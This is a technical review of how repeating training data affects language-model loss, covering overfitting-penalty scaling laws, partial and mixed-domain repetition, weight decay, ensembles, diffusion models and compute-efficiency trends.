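For a model with 146 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens, the four-constant law with the FineWeb coefficients predicts the lowest loss at nine or ten epochs. Muennighoff's team trained models of this size on the same amount of unique data and found the lowest loss at 59 epochs. With coefficients fitted to their runs, the same formula predicts about 70. The form of the law works well across projects, but a developer who borrowed the FineWeb coefficients would have stopped training far too early.

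### How far the law reaches

Lovelace and colleagues fitted their law to models of at most 1 billion parameters and say they cannot confirm its exponents at the scale of frontier models. The four-constant version is particularly uncertain at that scale. Its exponents imply that enlarging the model and the corpus together tenfold makes the same number of epochs about three times as harmful. The one-constant version implies that the harm would not change, which agrees better with Chai and Xiong's measurements.

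Muennighoff's largest model, which has 8.7 billion parameters and was trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, allows a rough check. The four-constant law with the FineWeb coefficients predicts a penalty of 0.04 nats, and the one-constant version predicts 0.014. The measured increase was 0.5 percent of the loss, or about 0.01 nats. This is only weak evidence that the simpler form extrapolates better, because the two projects trained their models differently.

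Lovelace's penalty law also describes the loss at the end of a run, but a developer can keep an earlier checkpoint. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) instead fitted the lowest loss reached at any point in training. Their overfitting term, c × N^γ/U^δ, depends on model size and unique data but not on the number of epochs. More epochs therefore never raise the loss in their formula, although too large a model still does. The formula had a lower error than five older forms in 16 of 18 extrapolation tests, but those forms did not include Lovelace's law. Baron and colleagues did compare it with Lovelace's law and generally found that Lovelace's fitted best. However, Lovelace's law predicts the result of a run of fixed length, while Bryant and Liu's predicts the best model that a developer could save along the way.

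The repeated runs behind the penalty law also stop at 16 epochs. Beyond that, the predicted penalty keeps growing, so the law cannot reproduce double descent, a pattern in some networks where the loss rises and then falls again as training continues. Muennighoff and colleagues observed double descent in several models trained on 100 million tokens. Their losses had risen by epoch 200 and fell again with further training.

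## Repeating only part of a corpus

The scaling laws for repeated text describe training runs that repeat every part of the corpus the same number of times. But in real training corpora, most of the text usually appears once and a smaller part appears many times, by accident or by design.

Some text is repeated by accident, because websites copy each other and the programs that remove copies miss some documents, paragraphs and sentences. Developers also repeat text on purpose when it is valuable and scarce. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a family of open language models, sorted web text into 20 quality levels and repeated the better levels more often. This gave better results than keeping only the top levels and repeating them equally. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same approach. *K2-V2* (2025) used the number of copies found on the web as an indirect sign of quality,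 giving documents with two to five copies a weight of 3 and documents with more than a thousand copies a weight of 10.

### Damage counted in lost parameters

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on mostly unique text with a small repeated part. The loss was worst when that part was repeated an intermediate number of times. In one case, repeating 0.1 percent of the data 100 times made a model with 800 million parameters perform like one with 400 million, although 90 percent of the training tokens were still unique. Hernandez and colleagues suspected that in this middle range a model can still memorize the repeated text, but doing so takes up much of its capacity.

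Lost parameters are hard to convert into lost compute because the conversion depends on model size and the amount of training data. In the corrected Chinchilla law, going from 800 to 400 million parameters raises the loss by about 0.105 nats, however long the training. That increase is equivalent to losing about half the compute in a compute-optimal run on 16 billion tokens, and about 60 percent in a run on 100 billion tokens. The 2022 study trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so the small models had far more text per parameter than the large ones, and losing the same fraction of parameters was equivalent to losing a different share of compute at each size.

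### One tenth of the tokens, repeated in different ways

In 2026, Chudnovsky and colleagues measured the harm from repetition in terms of compute. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 to 344 million parameters, on 5 to 80 tokens per parameter from a filtered web corpus with most duplicates already removed. In every run with repetition, a tenth of the tokens were repeated text from a separate pool, and the team scattered the copies at random among documents that appeared once.

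Each sweep kept model size and compute fixed and varied only the repeat count r and the size of the pool. The repeat count is the total number of times each pooled document appears, so r = 1 means no repetition. For a run of D tokens, the pool contains 0.1 × D/r unique tokens. For example, the 344-million-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter processes 6.9 billion tokens, 688 million of them from the pool. The pool can be 69 million unique tokens that appear 10 times each, or 0.69 million that appear 1,000 times each.

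The loss again peaked at an intermediate repeat count. Across the sweeps, the peak was 1.0 to 4.2 percent (median 3.1 percent) above the loss without repetition. The loss fell partway back when a smaller pool was repeated more times, and in every sweep the peak was at least 0.7 percent above the loss at the highest repeat count.

The worst repeat count fell from about 1,400 for the smallest model to about 155 for the largest, while the worst pool grew from about 50,000 tokens to 4.5 million. Training length made little difference to the repeat count. The fitted trend is

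r at the peak = 2.31 × 10^10 × N^(−0.96).

This formula can't hold for very large models, because at about 60 billion parameters it puts the most harmful repeat count at 1, which means no repetition. Chudnovsky and colleagues therefore treat it as a sign that larger models can memorize more, not as an exact forecast. In their fit, the most harmful pool grows as C^0.93, much faster than the number of training tokens but slightly slower than compute, although they describe it as growing faster than compute.

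The exponent also depends on which parameters one counts. Only 4.9 million of the smallest model's 34 million parameters lie outside the tables that convert tokens to and from numbers, compared with 169 million in the largest model. If one counts only the parameters outside these tables, the same shift from 1,400 to 155 repeats gives an exponent of about −0.6.

### From a few percent of loss to a third of the compute

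For the largest model, the team's fitted curve for runs without repetition converts the loss into compute as follows:

1. The run used about 1.42 × 10^19 FLOPs. Without repetition, the curve predicts a loss of 2.93 nats, which is 0.564 above its floor.
2. At the worst repeat count, the loss was about 0.64 nats above the floor. The loss itself rose by only 2.6 percent, but the distance to the floor rose by nearly 14 percent.
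3. On this curve, compute varies as the distance to the power −1/0.317, or about −3.15. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore (0.564/0.64)^3.15, or about 0.67.

At the worst repeat count, the smallest model lost 19 percent of its compute and the largest lost 33 percent. But on the fitted curve, loss rose more for the smallest model, by about 3.5 percent. That model's loss was 2.4 nats above the estimated floor, so the rise increased its distance from the floor by only 7 percent. The finding that larger models lose a greater share of their compute therefore depends on the estimate of the floor.

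The curve differs from the six runs it was fitted to by up to 0.015 nats, which for the largest model is equivalent to about 7 percent of the compute. The 33 percent figure still held when the team left out any one of those runs. They ran each setting once, on one corpus and one type of model.

### Why an intermediate repeat count is worst

Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same kind of peak in linear regression, so the peak doesn't require a neural network. Each label is a weighted sum of many random inputs, but the regression has access to only m of them, and the rest act like noise. It fits its m coefficients by least squares to a set of unique examples plus d examples that each appear r times.

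With r different examples, the noise partly cancels, and its variance in the fit grows in proportion to r. The r copies of one example all carry the same noise, so the variance grows as r². The expected test error is

S × [1 + tr(B⁻¹(C₁ + r²C₂)B⁻¹)], with B = C₁ + rC₂.

S is the variance of the unseen part of the label, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. C₁ is the matrix of summed products of the visible inputs over the unique examples, and C₂ is the same matrix for the repeated examples.

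The formula simplifies if repeated examples fill a fixed share f of the training set, unique examples far outnumber the coefficients, and the pool has fewer examples than there are coefficients. The trace is then roughly

f²q/(1 − f + fq)², where q = m/d.

Repetition does the most harm at q = (1 − f)/f. For f = 0.1, that is one repeated example for every nine coefficients, and the repetition raises the test error by about 2.8 percent. When q is small, the pool of repeated examples is large and their noise mostly cancels. When q is large, the learner fits each repeated example almost perfectly, but there are too few to disturb more than a small part of the model.

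The worst pool in this calculation grows in proportion to the number of coefficients, whereas in the language models it grew faster with model size N, roughly as N^1.84. The regression therefore explains why a peak exists and which way it moves, but not how quickly it moves. The 2.8 percent rise is close to those measured in language models, but this may be a coincidence, since squared error and language-model loss are different quantities.

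### Scarce text mixed with plentiful text

Chudnovsky's repeated documents were the same kind of text as the fresh ones, so repeating them gave the model no extra training on anything scarce. Repeating a small German corpus within a mostly English one does have a benefit, because the model gets more training on German. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, using more than 2,000 runs and models of 101 to 805 million parameters. The scarce part was German, French, Swahili, mathematics, scientific papers, Wikipedia or high-quality web text, and the rest was general text that never repeated.

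If scarce text makes up a share h of the D training tokens and contains U unique tokens, it is repeated r = hD/U times. Sedova and colleagues looked for the r that gave the lowest loss on held-out text of the scarce kind. The best r rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20, well above the four epochs that do little harm when a whole corpus is repeated. They attribute the difference to the general text in the rest of the training data, which keeps supplying new tokens and so limits overfitting.

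At the same training length, larger models did best with fewer repeats. They overfitted sooner but still reached a lower loss than smaller models. With 50 million unique German tokens, the best amount of German was 9.5 percent of training tokens for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9 percent for the 539-million-parameter model. The larger model trained on about five times as many tokens, so each German token appeared roughly 20 times in both cases. That was about the highest count the team tried for the larger model, so its best count could be higher.

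The number of repetitions that works best for German may not be best for the model as a whole. As the German corpus grew from 50 million to 1 billion tokens and took up a larger share of training, the smallest model's average score on English tests fell from 43.7 to 39.7 percent.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found that the best repetition counts were lower: 3 to 4 for medical text and Wikipedia, 4 to 5 for code, and 5 to 6 for mathematics. One likely reason is that their scarce corpora were larger relative to the run. A single pass through one of them supplied 2.5 to 10 percent of the training tokens, compared with 0.5 percent or less for Sedova's smallest German corpus. A very small corpus needs many passes to make up a useful share of the training. Li and colleagues also found that models tolerate fewer repeats when the learning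 rate starts to fall earlier in the run. Sedova's team kept the learning rate constant after a brief warm-up, so a count of 15 to 20 may be too high for a run that lowers the rate.

Whether larger models do best with fewer repeats depends on how much text they are trained on. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) trained every model on up to about 3.7 billion tokens, including repeats of WikiText, which has 117 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The best repeat count fell from about 24 for a model with 30 million parameters to about 5 for one with 1.17 billion. When Li's team instead increased training tokens in proportion to model size, the best count rose slightly.

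A developer can also enlarge the scarce part by lowering the standard for inclusion. With corpora of equal size, Sedova's team got the best results from the top 1 percent of web text by quality. But that slice held only 26 million tokens in their smallest setup. After 30 billion tokens of training, the best mixture using it had a loss of 2.80 nats, compared with 2.33 for one using the much larger band between the 90th and 99th percentiles. When the team made all the corpora ten times larger, the band from the 95th to the 99th percentile did best throughout.

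### Choosing a mixture from small runs

Developers often choose a data mixture in short runs and then use it in a long one. If the scarce corpus stays the same size, the longer run repeats it more times. For Zhou's 1.17-billion-parameter model, the best mixture at about a sixteenth of the full budget was WikiText alone, which meant two passes over it. At the full budget, training on WikiText alone would have meant about 32 passes, and the best mixture was only 15 percent WikiText.

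Zhou and colleagues corrected this by shrinking WikiText along with the run, so that each share gave the same repeat count as in the full run. A single set of short runs then came within 10 percentage points of the best share, compared with 85 without the correction. The method did worse than the ordinary one for the 30-million-parameter model, which needs many repeats and was left with too little unique text.

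Sedova's team put repetition into a scaling law for mixtures. They discount the scarce tokens with a formula like Muennighoff's and count the general tokens in full:

D′ = (1 − h)D + τU(1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁))).

The constant r₁ has the same role as R*, and τ is the value of a scarce token relative to a general one. The predicted loss is E + A/D′^α + γh, where γh is a penalty that rises with the share of scarce text.

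This law, fitted to the first half of the German runs, explained 95 percent of the variation in loss in the second half, with more weight on heavily repeated runs. A version that counted repeats as fresh tokens explained 78 percent. Applying a single discount to the whole mixture predicted loss less accurately than guessing the average. Across the experiments, using the share the law recommended wasted a median of 26 percent of the training tokens compared with the best share, while ignoring repetition wasted 88 percent.

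The law is less reliable for models larger than those used to fit it. For the 539-million-parameter German model, following the law's recommendation wasted 58 percent of the tokens. The law also can't reproduce overfitting during a run. For a fixed share and corpus, more training always increases D′ and lowers the predicted loss, but the measured loss eventually rose when the share was too high.

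### Equal averages, different losses

The average number of epochs, meaning total tokens divided by unique tokens, barely registers this kind of repetition. In Chudnovsky's runs with 344 million parameters, the possible pools give these averages:

| Appearances of each pooled document | Unique tokens in the pool | Unique tokens in the whole run | Average epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 688 million | 6.88 billion | 1.00 |
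| 10 | 69 million | 6.26 billion | 1.10 |
| 155 | 4.4 million | 6.20 billion | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 million | 6.19 billion | 1.11 |

The last three runs use the same compute and the same share of repeated text, and their averages are almost identical. Yet the damage is close to its worst at 155 appearances and smaller at both lower and higher counts. The worst case wasted a third of the compute.

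Laws fitted to whole-corpus repetition predict almost none of this damage if they use the average number of epochs. At 1.11 epochs, the effective-data formula counts more than 99 percent of the tokens as fresh, whether R* is 15.4 or 2.9. Lovelace's one-constant penalty, with the FineWeb coefficient, predicts a rise in loss of about 0.0001 nats, but the measured rise is roughly 0.08. Applying the penalty to the repeated pool alone gives a prediction that is far too high, at more than 270 nats. *InfoLaw* (2026) likewise reports that conventional scaling laws work well on unrepeated data but fail on mixtures that repeat the better text more often.

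The effect of repetition depends on the kind of text as well as the repeat count and the size of the pool. Li and colleagues held the share of scarce text fixed and replaced unique tokens with repeated ones. Going from one pass to four over mathematics raised the loss on held-out mathematics only slightly, but the loss on held-out Wikipedia text rose sharply with more than two passes over Wikipedia. In the mathematics runs, the loss on news and scientific papers hardly changed, so a test on general text could have missed the effect of repetition.

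## Training methods that get more from repeated data

The value of a repeated token depends on how the model is trained. When Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0, the R* they fitted to their runs rose from 7.75 to 13.97. Under the effective-data formula, sixteen epochs on the same text then count as about ten epochs' worth of fresh text, up from fewer than eight.

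Better training methods can save data, compute or both. Data efficiency is the amount of unique data that a reference method would need to reach a result, divided by the amount the tested method used. Compute efficiency is the compute-equivalent gain. Most methods that save a lot of data use far more compute.

### Stronger weight decay at equal compute

Weight decay adds almost no compute to a training step, so its effects can be compared at equal compute. Lovelace and colleagues trained similar grids of models at four weight-decay settings and fitted their overfitting-penalty law to each grid. The table gives the loss floor, E, and the overfitting coefficient, P, from the one-constant version of the law.

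| Weight decay | Floor E (nats) | Coefficient P | P relative to the usual setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.84 | 0.0231 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.91 | 0.0129 | 56% |
| 1.0 | 2.05 | 0.0071 | 31% |
| 3.0 | 2.79 | 0.0008 | 3.5% |

Strong weight decay wastes compute when text is plentiful. For a model with 250 million parameters and a single pass over 6 billion tokens, the fitted laws predict a loss of 2.82 nats with the usual weight decay and 2.97 with a weight decay of 1.0. With the usual setting, the model would reach 2.97 after about 2.5 billion tokens. Strong weight decay therefore has a compute-equivalent gain of about 0.4, which means that about 60 percent of the compute is wasted.

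The balance changes when the text runs out. For the same model with 200 million unique tokens, the four-constant laws predict these losses:

| Epochs | Compute (FLOPs) | Loss at weight decay 0.1 | Loss at weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10^17 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 3.30 | 3.33 |
| 8 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 3.21 | 3.20 |
| 12 | 3.6 × 10^18 | 3.27 | 3.17 |
| 16 | 4.8 × 10^18 | 3.41 | 3.18 |

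The best number of epochs rises from about 8 to about 12. The lowest loss falls by only about 0.04 nats, but training for too many epochs raises the loss much less.

The difference is larger when a developer can also change the model size. With 250 million unique tokens and the best split between model size and epochs, the law predicts that a weight decay of 1.0 overtakes 0.1 at about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOPs. Lovelace's team tested this by training the recommended models at 3 × 10^18, 5 × 10^18 and 10^19 FLOPs. The models with a weight decay of 1.0 reached perplexities of 22.93, 21.66 and 20.34, while those with 0.1 stayed between 22.9 and 23.4. Extra compute never brought the models with 0.1 close to a perplexity of 20.34, so on this evidence the compute-equivalent gain at that perplexity has no finite value.

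With twice as much unique text (500 million tokens), strong weight decay overtook the usual setting at a larger compute budget. The crossover predicted by the law was at about 10^19 FLOPs, and at that budget the usual setting was still slightly ahead (18.52 compared with 18.75). At 3 × 10^19 FLOPs, strong weight decay was ahead (16.63 compared with 18.16).

The full set of predicted crossovers shows how the best setting depends on both the budget and the amount of unique text:

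| Unique tokens | 0.5 overtakes 0.1 | 1.0 overtakes 0.5 | 3.0 overtakes 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.5 × 10^17 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 3.0 × 10^18 |
| 200 million | 9.0 × 10^17 | 3.8 × 10^18 | 1.6 × 10^19 |
| 400 million | 2.7 × 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^19 | not within the range studied |

At 5 × 10^18 FLOPs, for example, the best of the four settings is 3.0 for 100 million unique tokens, 1.0 for 200 million and 0.5 for 400 million. The best training method at a fixed compute budget can therefore depend on the corpus size.

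### Fixed data and unlimited compute

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025, accepted at ICLR 2026), Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how good a model can get from a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. Most of their experiments used 200 million tokens of web text. Their baseline recipe already repeated the text. For each model size, they tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs but kept weight decay at 0.1. This recipe's lowest loss was about 3.75 nats, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

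They then tuned weight decay together with the other two settings. The best values were far above the usual 0.1:

| Parameters | Weight decay | Epochs | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 |

These values don't transfer directly to other projects, because the optimizer shrinks each weight at every step by a fraction equal to the weight decay times the learning rate. At the peak learning rate, the weight decay of 3.2 in the last row removes 0.32 percent of each weight per step. Lovelace's runs used a weight decay of 1.0 and a peak learning rate of 0.0002, which removes 0.02 percent.

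With these settings, larger models were better at every size tried, up to 140 times the compute-optimal size for 200 million tokens. The losses followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

with N in billions of parameters. The tuned model with 300 million parameters reached 3.57 nats, well below the baseline's best.

Kim and colleagues also trained ensembles of same-sized models on the same text. Each model had a different random starting point and data order, and the researchers averaged the models' raw scores for each possible next token. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a loss below 3.43, the lowest that the fitted curve predicts for a single model of any size. One proposed reason is that text contains several patterns useful for the same prediction, and a single network tends to learn only some of them, while separately trained networks learn different ones.

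Members of a large ensemble should train for about twice the number of epochs that is best for a single model, and with half the weight decay, even though each member then overfits more.

### Why they compare limits

Once weight decay is tuned, the loss keeps falling as models grow, so there is no single best run to report. A comparison at one compute budget could also favor a method that stops improving just above that budget. Kim and colleagues therefore compare the limits of their fitted loss curves as model size or the number of ensemble members goes to infinity. The method with the lower limit has the lower loss at a large enough budget.

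For 200 million tokens, the limits are:

| Method | What goes to infinity | Estimated limit (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| One model with tuned weight decay | Model size | 3.43 |
| Ensemble of 300-million-parameter models, single-model settings | Number of members | 3.34 |
| The same ensemble with settings tuned for ensembles | Number of members | 3.27 |
| Ensemble of ever larger models | Both | 3.17 |

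To express these limits as data efficiency, the team trained models with the baseline recipe on 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve to the best losses. On that curve, the baseline would need 2.29 times as much text to match the limit for a single tuned model, and 5.17 times as much to match the limit for ensembles of ever larger models.

The first limit requires little extrapolation. According to the formula, the largest model is only about 0.04 nats above it, and without any extrapolation of model size that model is 2.09 times as data-efficient as the baseline. The second limit requires much more. The team trained at most five ensemble members at each of four model sizes, estimated a limit for each size, and then fitted a curve to those four limits. The best ensemble they trained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters, has a measured factor of 3.75, so more than a quarter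 of the factor of 5.17 comes from extrapolation.

Small errors in a limit also affect the data-efficiency factor. Repeating the single-model fits with three random seeds moved the limits by up to 0.02 nats, which changes the factor by about 6 percent.

The forecast for larger corpora is less certain. The curves for the three recipes have nearly the same exponent, between 0.23 and 0.24, and floor. If the exponents and floors are exactly equal across recipes, the data-efficiency factor is the same for any amount of text. But the fits cover only an eightfold range of corpus sizes, and the largest corpus is thousands of times smaller than those used to train current frontier models.

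### What the saved data cost in compute

The formula C ≈ 6ND approximates the compute used in these runs. Training the tuned 1.4-billion-parameter model for eight epochs on 200 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOPs. Under the rule for ensembles, each of the five members trains for 16 epochs, for a total of about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOPs. Raising data efficiency from 2.09 to 3.75 took ten times the compute, not counting the search for good settings.

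The same 1.3 × 10^20 FLOPs would train a model with about 1 billion parameters on 21 billion fresh tokens, the compute-optimal split. The corrected Chinchilla law predicts a loss of about 2.5 nats for that run, while the most optimistic limit on 200 million tokens is 3.17. Differences in corpora and tokenizers are probably too small to explain the gap. The ensemble makes good use of scarce text, but if more text is available, training a single model on it is a much better use of the compute.

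An ensemble also takes more compute to run, because every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues reduced this compute by distillation, which trains one small model to imitate a larger system. They used an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, with a combined loss of 3.32, to generate new text without any prompt. They then trained a new 300-million-parameter model from scratch on a mixture of the generated text and the original 200 million tokens. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best tuned single model, so it kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage and took an eighth of the compute to run. Distillation increases the training compute, because the developer has to train the eight teachers, generate the text and train the student.

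A 300-million-parameter model also improved when trained partly on text from a single teacher of the same size, roughly matching the 3.43 limit for single models. This method avoids training a large model or an ensemble, but it still requires two training runs and generating new text.

Kim and colleagues continued training Llama 3.2 3B, an existing language model, on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token corpus. An ensemble of eight models, each trained for several epochs, averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests. A single model trained on the whole corpus with its published settings scored 39.2 percent. The team reports this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency.

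Part of that factor comes from the settings of the reference run. On the same 4 billion tokens, using smaller batches alone raised the average from 30.6 to 34.5 percent, and the run on the full corpus did not get this improvement. The ensemble also saves compute only through its second epoch. Each epoch trains eight models on 4 billion tokens each, or 32 billion in total, so three epochs use 96 billion tokens, compared with 73 billion for the reference run. Stronger weight decay did not help in this setting.

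### The NanoGPT Slowrun

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is an open contest on the same question. Entrants get 100 million tokens of FineWeb text and may use as much compute and time as they like, and the lowest held-out loss wins. The name plays on the NanoGPT speedrun, where data is plentiful and entrants compete on training time.

In March 2026, Q Labs reported a tenfold gain in data efficiency. Its ensemble of ten models, each with 1.8 billion parameters, trained on 100 million tokens and matched a standard language model trained on a billion.

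The total implies ten members, so training the whole ensemble for one epoch takes about 1.1 × 10^19 FLOPs, and compute grows in proportion to the number of epochs. A compute-optimal single pass over a billion fresh tokens would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOPs, so the ensemble would use 36 times as much even with one epoch per member.

The factor of 10 is not directly comparable with the 3.75 that Kim's team measured, because the contest uses half as much text, larger models and a different baseline. A baseline with poorly chosen settings needs more text to reach any given loss, which makes the factor larger.

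### Diffusion language models

Another way to get more from each token is to change what the model has to predict. Masked diffusion models get new prediction tasks from the same text in every epoch. Each time a passage comes up, the training program hides a random share of its tokens, from none to all, and the model predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides.

To write text, the model starts with every position hidden and fills in the positions over several steps.

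Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary next-token models on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens. With 100 million tokens, the best ordinary model reached a loss of 3.71 nats after 50 epochs, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. The comparison slightly favors the ordinary models, because the diffusion loss is an upper bound on the quantity that the ordinary loss measures exactly.

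With little compute, diffusion is much worse. Earlier single-epoch studies had found that it needs up to 16 times the compute of an ordinary model to reach the same loss. Prabhudesai's team fitted scaling laws to both types and estimated the compute at which diffusion overtakes:

log₁₀ C = (log₁₀ U + 1.050)/0.460.

The threshold grows as U^2.17, where U is the number of unique tokens. For 100 million unique tokens it is about 4.7 × 10^19 FLOPs, roughly 16,000 times what a compute-optimal single pass over the same text uses. For 10 billion it is about 10^24 FLOPs.

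Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found the crossover in larger runs. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 96 billion total tokens, of which between 0.5 billion and 96 billion were unique. Diffusion models did better when there was little unique text, and the crossover came later as the amount of unique text grew. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well on benchmarks as an ordinary model trained on 1.5 billion, so it needed about a third as much unique data.

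Their largest test used 10 billion unique tokens, mostly Python code. A diffusion model and an ordinary model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, went through them about 150 times, using roughly 1.5 × 10^22 FLOPs each. The diffusion model took the lead early on one pair of coding tests and near the end on another, in both cases with far less compute than the 10^24 FLOPs that the earlier formula gives for 10 billion tokens. The two results don't contradict each other, but they show that the crossover point depends heavily on how one measures it. The formula compares losses on web text and assumes the best size for the ordinary model, whereas the coding comparison fixed the size and scored working programs.

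Ni and colleagues estimate that a diffusion model needs over 100 times as much training compute to reach its best performance as an ordinary model needs to reach its own. If the diffusion model fills in one token per step, it also takes 16 to 4,700 times as many operations to generate text, depending on the text's length. Much of this work can run in parallel, so the difference in waiting time is smaller.

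### Whether the ordinary models had a fair chance

Both groups used the same settings for diffusion and ordinary models, and said this might put diffusion at a disadvantage because developers had tuned those settings for ordinary models. But developers had also tuned them for fresh data. Prabhudesai's team used a weight decay of 0.1 throughout, as did Ni's team in its coding runs, and this value leads to severe overfitting under heavy repetition.

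Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, tested this objection directly. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens and measured average accuracy on six language tests:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, weight decay 0.1 | 46.8% |
| Ordinary, with input tokens hidden at random | 48.0% |
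| Diffusion | 48.1% |
| Ordinary, weight decay 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Ordinary, with 10% dropout | 51.3% |

Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step, here in the layers that process each token separately. All five runs processed the same number of tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOPs, so the two regularized models beat diffusion without extra training compute, and they still need much less compute to run. Nearly half of the dropout model's lead over diffusion comes from a single test, but the dropout model also scored higher on the other five.

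In the second row, hiding input tokens while keeping the usual next-token objective gave almost the same accuracy as full diffusion. Most of diffusion's advantage in this experiment therefore seems to come from the varied inputs rather than the new objective.

Other tests suggest that diffusion plays a larger role. Ni and colleagues tried hiding 10 to 90 percent of an ordinary model's input and, separately, applying dropout at the same rates. Moderate amounts of either helped, but neither matched diffusion. Prabhudesai and colleagues found no benefit from hiding tokens or from dropout on the attention weights, but they came close to diffusion's loss by training an ordinary model to predict each passage in 16 different orders.

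The amount of text per parameter may explain part of the disagreement. Gao's models had five unique tokens per parameter and Ni's had one, and Ni's team found that diffusion overtakes ordinary models sooner when the model is large for its data. Ni's diffusion models were also still improving when training stopped. But neither Ni's nor Prabhudesai's tests of added noise included stronger weight decay. In Kim's experiments, tuning weight decay and the other settings for a 300-million-parameter model brought its loss 0.18 nats below the baseline's best, slightly more than diffusion's lead of 0.16 in Prabhudesai's runs. The comparison is rough because the corpora differ, but it gives reason to doubt that diffusion would keep its full advantage over a well-tuned ordinary model. The decisive experiment would compare fully tuned models of both types, and ensembles, on the same text and with the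 same compute.

### Data augmentation that restores the single-pass law

Hiding tokens is a form of data augmentation, which means altering training examples so that each repetition is different. Hiding tokens removes information from the text, whereas in physics an alteration can sometimes produce a new example that is exactly correct.

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained networks to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom. Rotating a molecule rotates these forces with it but doesn't change its energy, so a rotated copy is a valid training example with a known answer.

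They first trained on 34 million molecules in a single pass, then on 1 percent of them for 100 epochs. Both runs process the same number of examples. For a network with no built-in knowledge of rotation, the loss on the small set followed a power law in the early epochs and then departed from it as the network overfitted. With augmentation, the power law held for all 100 epochs, and its coefficients were close to those for fresh data:

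| Training data | Fitted law, with C in units of 10^15 FLOPs |
|---|---|
| All molecules, one epoch | L = 0.928 × C^(−0.142) |
| 1% of molecules, 100 epochs, augmented | L ≈ 0.96 × C^(−0.14) |

If the exponents are equal, the difference in the first coefficient is equivalent to losing about a fifth of the compute, though rounding in the second exponent could account for much of it. Augmentation therefore improved data efficiency nearly 100-fold with little or no extra compute. No method for text has come close to this. However, augmentation did not make the network more compute-efficient than a single pass over fresh data.

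For this task, the architecture determined the scaling exponent, and augmentation only kept the simpler network on its own scaling curve when the data ran out. eSEN, another network in the study, has the effects of rotation built in, so it gains nothing from seeing rotated copies. Its loss fell as about C^(−0.40) in a single pass, and the same law held over 100 epochs on the small set without augmentation. Its lead over the augmented network grew with compute.

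## Efficiency trends estimated from published models

Published efficiency trends usually give the time it takes to halve the compute needed for a fixed result. Most come from comparing models that different teams trained in different years, on different amounts of data and for different numbers of epochs. If teams began to repeat their data more or less often over those years, that change may account for part of the measured progress.

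### AlexNet-level accuracy on a fixed set of images

The best-known trend for images starts with AlexNet, a 2012 network that set off much of the current interest in neural networks. It learned from the training set of ImageNet, about 1.28 million labeled pictures. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, asked how much compute newer networks need to match it. Their target was 79.1 percent top-5 accuracy, which means that the correct label is among the network's five best guesses in 79.1 percent of cases. They trained most of the networks themselves from open-source code and calculated compute as

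operations per image × images per epoch × epochs.

Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to reach the target fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. All the networks trained on the same images, so the amount of unique data, U, was fixed, and compute could fall only through fewer epochs or less compute per epoch. The table shows the split for the networks that held the record at some point, with epochs calculated from AlexNet's 90.

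| Network | Epochs to reach the target | Saving from fewer epochs | Saving from cheaper epochs | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | about 8 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | about 11 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | about 24 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | about 20 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 4 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

Fewer epochs account for about 82 percent of EfficientNet-b0's saving on a logarithmic scale, but less than half of the saving for ShuffleNet v2, the previous record holder. Hernandez and Brown call the saving from fewer epochs data efficiency. But EfficientNet-b0 was still trained on all 1.28 million images, so the experiment doesn't show that fewer images would be enough.

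With a fixed set of pictures, the saving also depends on how well each network learns from repeated ones. The effective-data constant for text, R* = 15.4, gives a rough estimate of this effect, though it may be far off for images. By this estimate, AlexNet's 90 epochs count as about 16 epochs of fresh pictures, and EfficientNet's 4 epochs count as 3.7. With an unlimited supply of new pictures, the factor of 22 from training for fewer epochs would shrink to 4.4, and the total saving would be about 9-fold instead of 44-fold.

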